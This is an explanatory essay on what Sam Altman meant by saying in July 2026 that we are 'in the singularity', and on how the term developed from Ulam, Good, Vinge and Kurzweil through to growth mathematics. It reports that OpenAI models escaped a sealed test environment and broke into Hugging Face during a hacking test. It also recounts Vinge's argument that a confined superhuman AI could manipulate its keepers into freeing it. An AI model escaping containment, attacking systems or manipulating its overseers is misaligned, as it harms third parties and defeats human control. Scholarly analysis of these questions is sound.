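# What "singularity" means in Sam Altman's July 2026 claim, and what the term meant before

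## What Altman said in July 2026

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point or period in history that accelerating technology would bring about. In most versions, artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence, begins to improve itself, and changes the world faster than anyone can foresee or control. The idea is most common in science fiction but also appears in futurism and philosophy, and writers have nearly always placed it in the future. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, placed it in the present when he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on Saturday 25 July 2026.

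News outlets in several countries quoted the sentence within two days. Most added a definition of "singularity" that did not come from Altman.

### The episode and its wording

The podcast was *Relentless*, on which Ti Morse interviews company founders, many of whom make hardware such as drones and nuclear reactors. Morse (2026), in *Sam Altman*, subtitled the episode "How to Start a Startup" and listed its length as just under 70 minutes. The subtitle is accurate, judging by The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, a digest for founders and investors. It reduced the conversation to ten points, most of them business advice or company history, such as the days in which ChatGPT reached its first million users, OpenAI's decision to chase a rival that was far ahead in coding tools, a tour of 28 countries in 35 days, and the low ambitions of people who have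 spent years in large companies. The singularity passage begins about 16 minutes and 46 seconds in, according to Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, a report for the Turkish technology site Teknoblog.

English-language outlets quoted parts of that passage. A longer version appeared in Chinese in *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, published by the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). In that version, Altman explains what motivates him, saying that the work he and his colleagues are doing now is the most interesting and important thing he can imagine. The sentence that made the headlines follows, and then "This is the moment," which *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes. Ten years earlier, he said, it had been a distant dream at best. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) quotes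 him as continuing, "Now we're actually in the moment," which he and his colleagues used to discuss "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way." He said he had waited for it his whole life and expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world."

The published quotations differ in small ways. ABC News has "We're now" where Quiroz-Gutierrez has "We are now", and it leaves out "This is the moment". The omission matters slightly more, because the phrase suggests a specific date, which Altman apparently did not mean. Wallstreetcn also quotes him as saying that everything is growing exponentially at a mad pace and that no single moment looks like the tipping point. That quotation was translated into Chinese and back into English, so its meaning is more reliable than its exact wording. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* gives it some support, paraphrasing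 him as saying that the world is moving into the singularity gradually.

In the same qualification, Altman called the present another decisive period, when the curve could bend either way, as it could when OpenAI was starting out ten years earlier. So although he denied that progress has a tipping point, he held that people's choices now might be one.

When he discussed those choices in this interview, Altman worried more about other people than about an AI escaping human control, which is what many people take "singularity" to mean. He said some of the "alternative visions painted by other companies" are "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. Al Jazeera took this as a reference to Anthropic, a competitor whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns of AI's dangers. According to The VC Corner, Altman feared that a handful of firms would decide they should run the technology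 on everyone else's behalf, and he wanted to prevent that by making it cheap and spreading it widely.

### What he did not announce

Neither the VC Corner's ten-point digest nor the news reports mention Altman announcing a new model, benchmark score or experimental result. The only figure near the passage is a claim in Wallstreetcn's summary that scientists have become two to three times as productive. Altman had already published that estimate in a June 2025 essay, where he attributed it to what scientists were telling him.

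Altman did not define the word in any sentence the press quoted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the 2025 essay doesn't define it either. Without a definition, it is hard to say what would have counted against the claim. It is also hard to say how settled Altman himself was on it, because by December he was speaking of being "on the eve of the singularity," as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

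ABC News gave its own explanation of the term, opening its story by saying that Altman claims AI has crossed a threshold at which it "can improve itself", setting off progress that people may struggle to control. None of the Altman quotes in the story mentions self-improvement or a loss of control, but someone who read only that story would reasonably conclude that he had announced a self-improving machine.

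### What had just happened in AI

The misreading was understandable, because the week had been an eventful one. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, during an internal test of their hacking skills, got out of their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its rival, answered a post on X about recent AI advances, the intrusion among them, with "We are in the Singularity." Wallstreetcn reproduced the events in that post:

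| When, in 2026 | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April | A breakthrough on Erdős problem 1196 | Primitive sets: sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another |
| April | Anthropic's Project Glasswing turned up a large batch of "zero-day" vulnerabilities | Flaws in software that its makers did not yet know about |
| 20 May | An internal OpenAI reasoning model disproved the unit distance conjecture, after 80 years | How many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart |
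| 20 July | A counterexample refuted the Jacobian conjecture, after 87 years | Whether a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant always has a polynomial inverse |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | An AI attack on a real company during a test |

Wallstreetcn reported that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came after someone casually put the question to Claude, Anthropic's model. In the same article, it credited GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released earlier in July, with settling a 20-year-old statistics problem in 90 minutes, and a version of that model with solving one of five open problems in quantum information that a research centre in Gdańsk had posed.

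These capabilities were new, and the mathematical ones especially would have surprised most specialists a few years earlier. But everything in the table was public before the episode came out, and some of it was a competitor's work. Altman's remarks about mathematics in the interview were commentary on these published results. He compared AI to a genie that grants a wish and leaves the wisher unsure what he has unlocked. According to The VC Corner, his clearest current example was a model that solved a decades-old problem in days. He expected most jobs to adapt better than people fear, but singled out mathematics as a possible exception.

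Altman was not the first industry leader to talk this way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that Musk had been making the same claim since January, while Amodei preferred the phrase "the AI exponential." In May, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had said the world was in the "foothills of the singularity," which suggests that the singularity itself is still some way off.

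### The vocabulary of the dispute

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The term refers only to this level of ability, however it is reached.

One proposed route is *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Harris, summarizing work by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the steps. First, people invent a system that can improve itself. Second, a round of improvement leaves the system better equipped for the next round. Third, the process may repeat many times, perhaps very quickly, until the system is much smarter than the average person. The argument depends on the second step, because a round of improvement could make an AI better at translation or chess but no better at improving AI.

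In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway growth that such a loop might cause an *intelligence explosion*. RSI is the mechanism, and the explosion is one possible result. The loop might also run slowly, or gradually stop because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that philosophers who defend the explosive version rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

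*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one might last years or decades. Fortune (2025) instead used the word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, so one writer's takeoff can begin well before another's. Under either definition, someone can believe in both superintelligence and a slow takeoff, and Fortune attributed roughly this view to Altman.

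Press coverage tends to conflate these terms. Sanders, for instance, says people often treat the intelligence explosion as a synonym for the singularity, and adds that the AI would develop "a need for self-preservation" along the way. The loop that Harris describes does not require such a need. An AI could in principle design its successor simply because its makers told it to.

### The four conditions and the objection

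Most of Altman's critics relied on what may be called the classical sense of "singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, defines it as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence and beginning to improve itself, which triggers an acceleration so rapid that people can no longer predict or control it. This definition has four conditions: superhuman AI, self-improvement, unpredictability and loss of human control.

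One of these conditions can hold without another. A chess program can be superhuman at chess without improving itself. Financial markets are hard to predict, but nobody considers them superintelligent. An AI might improve itself while its makers can still switch it off.

Not all definitions include all four conditions. Thorstad examines the hypothesis that artificial agents able to improve themselves will soon be "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than an ordinary person. That covers the first two conditions and adds speed, but leaves out prediction and control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, emphasised those two. He told Al Jazeera that the singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI is transforming civilisation "in ways we cannot control or predict", and he treated recursive self-improvement as the most likely way of getting there. "We aren't there yet,"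 he added. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an AI in the singularity would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself.

Critics objected that no AI in July 2026 met the conditions for a singularity in the classical sense, so Altman could say it had arrived only by using the word for something milder. If they were right, his claim was about the word's meaning, and no machine gained a new ability on 25 July.

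## What the word meant before: von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Altman's critics held him to what they took to be the established definition. Most of it comes from von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, in texts dated between 1958 and 2005. All four expected technology to bring about a break in history, but they disagreed about what would cause it and whether people would still be in charge afterwards.

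### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers, died in February 1957. A long memoir by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), mentions the singularity in one sentence. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

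Ulam does not mention thinking machines in the sentence or near it. He reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science just before it, and turns to his friend's sense of humour just after. A few pages later he describes von Neumann's work on electronic computing and automata, but he says it grew out of research on turbulent fluids and does not connect it with the singularity.

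The phrase may not be von Neumann's, because Ulam put quotation marks around the worry about science but not around the sentence on the singularity. It is also unclear what would end ordinary human affairs, and Ulam's sentence fits a catastrophe as well as a golden age. Von Neumann sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles, and after the Second World War he thought another calamity extremely likely.

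On the next page, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting political events to "a sort of analytic continuation," the mathematical technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. That technique can fail at a singularity. The metaphor may therefore have been about the limits of extrapolation, which would bring it closer to later uses of the word, but this is a guess.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil quoted the sentence in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). He presented it as von Neumann's own words and cut the part about changes in how people live. He also credited von Neumann with the idea that progress is exponential, though Ulam had written only that it was accelerating. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had described the sentence more accurately in *The Coming Technological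 Singularity* (1993), calling it a paraphrase and remarking that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect."

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the statement that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. It could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

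Good added that this conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Vinge quotes the whole sentence, but many others, including Kurzweil and the collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth, stop just before this condition. The omission makes Good look more confident than he was. In the full sentence, people might lose control of the machine, and they would depend on its advice to keep control.

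Good's explosion starts from a machine that already far surpasses the cleverest person at everything intellectual. In many press accounts, an AI starts to improve itself first and becomes superintelligent as a result. Good also described each machine building a successor rather than rewriting itself, and wrote that "later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines."

Good wrote that the explosion would change society "in an unimaginable way," and asked of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was more willing to predict the date, judging it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He did not call any of this a singularity.

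The fear of losing control is older than Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Muehlhauser also traces Good's account of the intelligence explosion to 1959, six years before Good named it.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge, of San Diego State University's mathematics department, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity."

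Vinge wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then go through a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He was complaining partly as a novelist, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The passage that introduces the word includes two of the four conditions, superhuman intelligence and unpredictability, but doesn't mention self-improvement or loss of control.

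Both are in the 1993 essay, which Vinge wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways in which it might happen:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up," along with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
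- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human mind.

Only the first of Vinge's paths is what people in 2026 usually mean by the singularity. The last two make people superhuman, and in the second they are part of the superhuman entity. Vinge took these other paths seriously. He called one group of them "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI, because humans have already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. Of all his proposed projects for amplifying intelligence, he thought using the Internet as a joint human and machine tool was moving fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else."

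Vinge did, however, require the result to be superhuman intelligence. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed." Later in the essay he also used "essence" to describe the intellectual runaway that would follow, so he seems to have regarded the superhuman mind and the runaway as one development. His reasoning was close to Good's. He argued that greater-than-human intelligence would drive much faster progress, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time.

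Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be like ours but run much faster, while a "strongly" superhuman one would also differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind.

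Vinge gave unusually precise dates. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Altman made his claim in 2026, which is within that range.

Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and to surprise perhaps even the researchers who set it off. The "Post-Human era" might begin a month or two later, or a day or two. But he also expected years of visible symptoms first. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the time this took had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that his age might explain the impression. In Vinge's terms, someone who saw these symptoms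 would be approaching the Singularity but not yet in it.

Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that the change would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control," and that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also rejected the idea that people could safely use such a machine's answers by keeping it locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, they could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work either, because the rules would make it less capable and competition would favour machines without them. He thought people could still choose the initial conditions, as someone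 starting an avalanche might, but he was unsure which choice would be right.

He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded," but he ended the essay with several pages of speculation about what strongly superhuman minds might be like. Among other things, he asked whether parts of an ego could merge and what ethics would suit such beings.

Other writers soon used the word more loosely. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story in which the Singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms people, with no mention of superhuman minds. Vinge's definition would not allow people to control the Singularity, but a character in a 1996 novel by Ken MacLeod looks forward to the day "when we control the Singularity," as people learned to control fire.

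### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

Kurzweil moved the idea furthest from a single event. *The Six Epochs* defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology will change so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed." He wrote in 2005 that we were already "in the early stages of this transition" because technology was reaching the part of the exponential curve where growth becomes noticeable.

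Kurzweil's growth curve has no break. He stresses that growth rates will stay finite, "although extraordinarily large," and that the Singularity is the nearly vertical stretch. He expects it to seem like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. He places it in a history of six epochs that runs from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology. It starts with the fifth, when human intelligence and technology merge. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe.

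Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with machines changes what the other conditions mean. He predicts that machines will far surpass the human brain and redesign themselves in a cycle that an unaided person can't follow. But he insists that these machines "will be human, even if they are not biological," and expects people to "gain power over our fates," including over how long they live. He also says the Singularity will amplify the ability to act on destructive inclinations. To people who choose to stay as they are, he expects the superhuman intelligences to appear as devoted servants. Vinge compared the relation between such intelligences and people to the one between people and animals, and didn't find the comparison very reassuring.

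Kurzweil thinks that seeing past the Singularity is difficult, "although not impossible." He compares the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return or be seen from outside. Physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one, and he thinks people can likewise say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045 and expected the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. The date also appears in a set of questions and answers about the book, where he seems to have made the definition stricter. Asked whether the "intimate merger" of people and technology is the Singularity, he answers, "No, that's just the precursor." There, the Singularity comes when machine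 intelligence redesigns itself so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow, but in the chapter it begins with the merger. Kurzweil also wrote in a magazine article of a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence," which does not fit well with his smooth curve. He can therefore be quoted in support of either a long transition or a threshold.

Kurzweil expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, according to the publisher's sample of *The Singularity is Nearer*, and he dated the Singularity sixteen years later, to 2045. A 2011 *New Yorker* article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary, confused the two milestones when it described his Singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, if not stronger.

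### Sorting the meanings

By 2007 the confusion was irritating some of the people who took the idea most seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, set out three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each a core claim and a stronger one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can forecast fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
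| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could know what they would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, in a feedback loop | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it | Good, Yudkowsky |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event horizon school says no one can predict. He is also assuming a pace that the explosion school expects to speed up as soon as such an AI exists. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste."

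He named Vinge's event horizon as the original meaning. This is right if he meant the technological singularity as Vinge introduced it, though Ulam had used the word "singularity" in print 25 years earlier. The absolute version, that nothing beyond the horizon can be predicted, is harder to attribute to Vinge, because he speculated freely about life after the Singularity. Yudkowsky chose the label "event horizon". In 1983 Vinge wrote of the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, not the horizon around it.

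Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Four resemble the ones above: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, an intelligence explosion, and the emergence of superintelligence by whatever means. A fifth is "self improving technology," in which better technology speeds up the development of new technology. This is a much weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, since better machine tools have long helped people build better machine tools. The other four are a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, and infinite progress in a finite time. Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who thought the last one plausible.

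More than half of the nine meanings do not require a machine smarter than people. Sandberg adds that a singularity might be local or global, and that it might run at the speed of computers or at the speed of history. Writers also disagree about whether the event itself, its uniqueness, the process or the long trend matters most. Sandberg notes that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of the meanings at once, and that some critics would rather drop the word. In the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of academic essays, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) avoid choosing one meaning and describe the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation.

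The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the term in *The Singularity* (2010). In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. The sense between these, which he calls perhaps the core one, is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite.

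He then restates Good's argument so that critics can see which step to dispute. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ as one that exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters," such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence.

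Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, although he thought that years would not be unreasonable for the later steps. An intelligence explosion that took half a century could therefore satisfy his definition, which does not mention loss of human control. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

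Yudkowsky identified unpredictability as the original meaning of "singularity," and Chalmers identified self-improvement as its core meaning. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but someone testing Altman's claim against the older sense of the word would look for different things depending on which account he followed.

### The critics' definition compared with the older texts

The definition by Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney requires both, along with superhuman intelligence and loss of control. The table lists it alongside the four older texts.

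| Text | Superhuman | Self-improving | Unpredictable | Uncontrollable | Sudden or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam on von Neumann, 1958 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied at most | Not mentioned | Accelerating approach to a single point |
| Good, 1965 | Yes | Yes, each machine designs a better one | Partly | Left open | An "explosion," with no stated length |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, but perhaps as enhanced people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sudden, after years of symptoms |
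| Kurzweil, 2005 | Yes, through merger with people | Yes | Partly | No, if people merge with the machines | Gradual, but abrupt to the unenhanced |
| Riemer and Peter, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rapid |

Vinge's essay is the only older text that meets all four conditions. He took the mechanism from Good, found a precursor for the word in Ulam, and added his own claims about the limits of foresight and control. The critics' demanding definition had therefore been in circulation for 33 years, so they did not invent it to embarrass Altman. It stays close to Good and Vinge, but it is a composite and not the word's first meaning. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention machines, and Vinge's first printed use meets only two of the conditions.

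The critics' version is also narrower than Vinge's, because it requires the superhuman intelligence to be a machine. Vinge would also have counted people who became superhuman through close links with computers.

Current reference works and news stories simplify further. The encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity* defines the singularity by growth beyond human control and unpredictable change, then attributes to Good a model in which an "upgradable intelligent agent" goes through cycles of self-improvement. The definition is close to Vinge's, but Good wrote of machines that design other machines, not of an upgradable agent. Sanders, in *Newsweek*, similarly combines human control and comprehension in one definition, and adds that the singularity has "no set date." There is no agreed date, but the two writers who did most to popularise the word both proposed one. Vinge gave a range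 ending in 2030, and Kurzweil gave 2045.

Of the four versions, Kurzweil's is the closest to what Altman described in July. It is a period rather than a moment, it follows a smooth curve, and people come out of it more powerful. Kurzweil declared its early stages under way 21 years before Altman did, but he called them the early stages of a transition and reserved the word "Singularity" for the point at which machines redesign themselves too fast for ordinary people to follow.

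## Fast growth and a mathematical singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value, or stops behaving as it does nearby. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it is undefined. It equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical chapter on Kurzweil and his predecessors, explains the technological term this way, with the rate of progress as the function that goes to infinity.

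However, Kurzweil and Altman both describe progress as exponential, and an exponential curve has no singularity. Becker gives the example of a bank account that opens with one dollar and doubles every day. It holds more than $1,000 on the eleventh day, more than a billion on the thirty-first, and more than a quintillion a month after that. No bank could pay out such a sum, but the balance on any given day is still finite.

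### The growth equation

Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how strongly the growing quantity speeds up its own growth. One equation covers the main cases:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here I is the quantity, such as a population or some measure of machine intelligence, and dI/dt is its growth rate. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback.

If p is 1, the rate of growth is proportional to the amount already there, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is between 0 and 1, growth still speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. This is usually called hyperbolic growth.

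Suppose that k is 0.1, p is 2, and I starts at 1. Then 1/I starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per unit of time, so I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). I reaches 2 at t = 5, 4 at t = 7.5, 8 at t = 8.75 and 100 at t = 9.9. At t = 10, 1/I reaches zero and I becomes infinite. With the same k and p = 1, I would be about 2.7 at t = 10 and would keep growing after that.

If one doubling takes a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on, infinitely many doublings happen within two years. An exponential process that doubles once a year would grow fourfold in that time.

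A quantity that keeps doubling becomes infinite in finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If successive doublings took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but the total time would slowly grow past any limit, and the quantity would never become infinite. The size of p also affects when a quantity becomes infinite. With k = 0.1 and p = 1.1, it happens at t = 100 instead of t = 10.

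### The population forecast for November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit such a curve to real data had its singularity in the autumn of 2026. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026." They began with a difference between people and other animals. Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, because its members compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at keeping its members alive, and the growth rate per person might rise with the number of people. In terms of the equation above, p would be greater than 1. The best fit made it almost exactly 2, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

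The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to this formula, in which t is the calendar year:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026. The formula matches the historical estimates to within about 7 percent on average. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the true figure was roughly 3 billion. The authors thought technology would keep everyone fed, so their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes the paper as something of a sensation that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed.

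For decades the forecast looked accurate, or if anything too low. A 1987 follow-up in *Science* by Umpleby, of George Washington University, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the years in which the population reached each of its last few doublings. The last column below shows what the formula gives for the same years.

| World population | Year reached | Time taken to double | Formula's figure for that year |
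|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1805 | Over 300 years | 0.9 billion |
| 2 billion | 1926 | 121 years | 1.9 billion |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 48 years | 3.5 billion |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 48 years | 37 billion |

Until 1974, the population's doubling times shortened roughly as the formula predicted. The next doubling should have taken about 27 years, but it took 48. In Hart's words, the population had slowed to "merely exponential growth." The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the world had fewer than 8 billion. Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

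The passing of the date does not by itself refute the forecast. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's explanation that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. But even with the singularity moved to the latest date in that margin and the rest of the formula unchanged, the formula gives about 33 billion people today.

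The prediction failed because the birth rate fell. Hart reports that women had about five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2. Cohen explains that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ended with a call to cut the birth rate to about half, or just over two children per family, though more through taxes and laws than free choice. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the doomsday was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some kind of control to stop the growth.

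An infinite population is impossible, so the formula had to fail before its singularity in November 2026, but that date did not indicate what would happen instead. The formula failed about thirty years before then, for a reason that nobody could have found in the 24 data points. More historical data does not remove the problem. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, found a hyperbolic period beginning around 1700, and extrapolated its singularity to 2030.

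AI could arguably bring the old trend back. Alexander (2019), in "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled," describes the historical pattern as a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed. If AI lets a society turn money into researchers without waiting for children to grow up, the loop might start again. This is a reason p might be above 1 for technology in the future, but it doesn't provide a date, and the new loop could break as the old one did.

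### One smooth curve

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards," but is really "one smooth curve." This correctly describes an exponential. At any point on the curve, the quantity is twice what it was one doubling period earlier and half what it will be one doubling period later. A graph scaled so that the present value is 1 therefore looks the same whether it is drawn now, ten years ago or ten years from now. Where the curve seems to take off depends on the scale of the axes, which is a weakness in Kurzweil's claim that technology had reached the part of the curve where growth becomes noticeable.

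So if Altman's image is right, no point on the curve is the singularity, and nothing in the curve's shape distinguishes July 2026 from other dates. A point can still matter because the curve crosses some threshold there, such as the level of the best human mathematicians. But the curve doesn't determine which threshold matters, so anyone who chooses one has to argue for it.

Altman's essay also contains a reason to doubt the image. He imagined AI doing a decade of research in a year or a month, and said the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different." If research kept speeding up in this way, doubling times would get shorter and the curve would stop being exponential.

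Kurzweil plotted major events in evolution and technology and saw an exponential trend. Becker objects that the chart really shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. The gaps between events shrink toward the date of the chart, but this may be only because people tend to list recent events in more detail.

### Current doubling times

The most widely quoted measure of AI growth is the *time horizon*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has each AI attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of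 success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR compared exponential and hyperbolic fits to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR (2026) gives the doubling time over that period as about seven months.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the most recent estimate, 3.6 months. The doubling time has therefore roughly halved.

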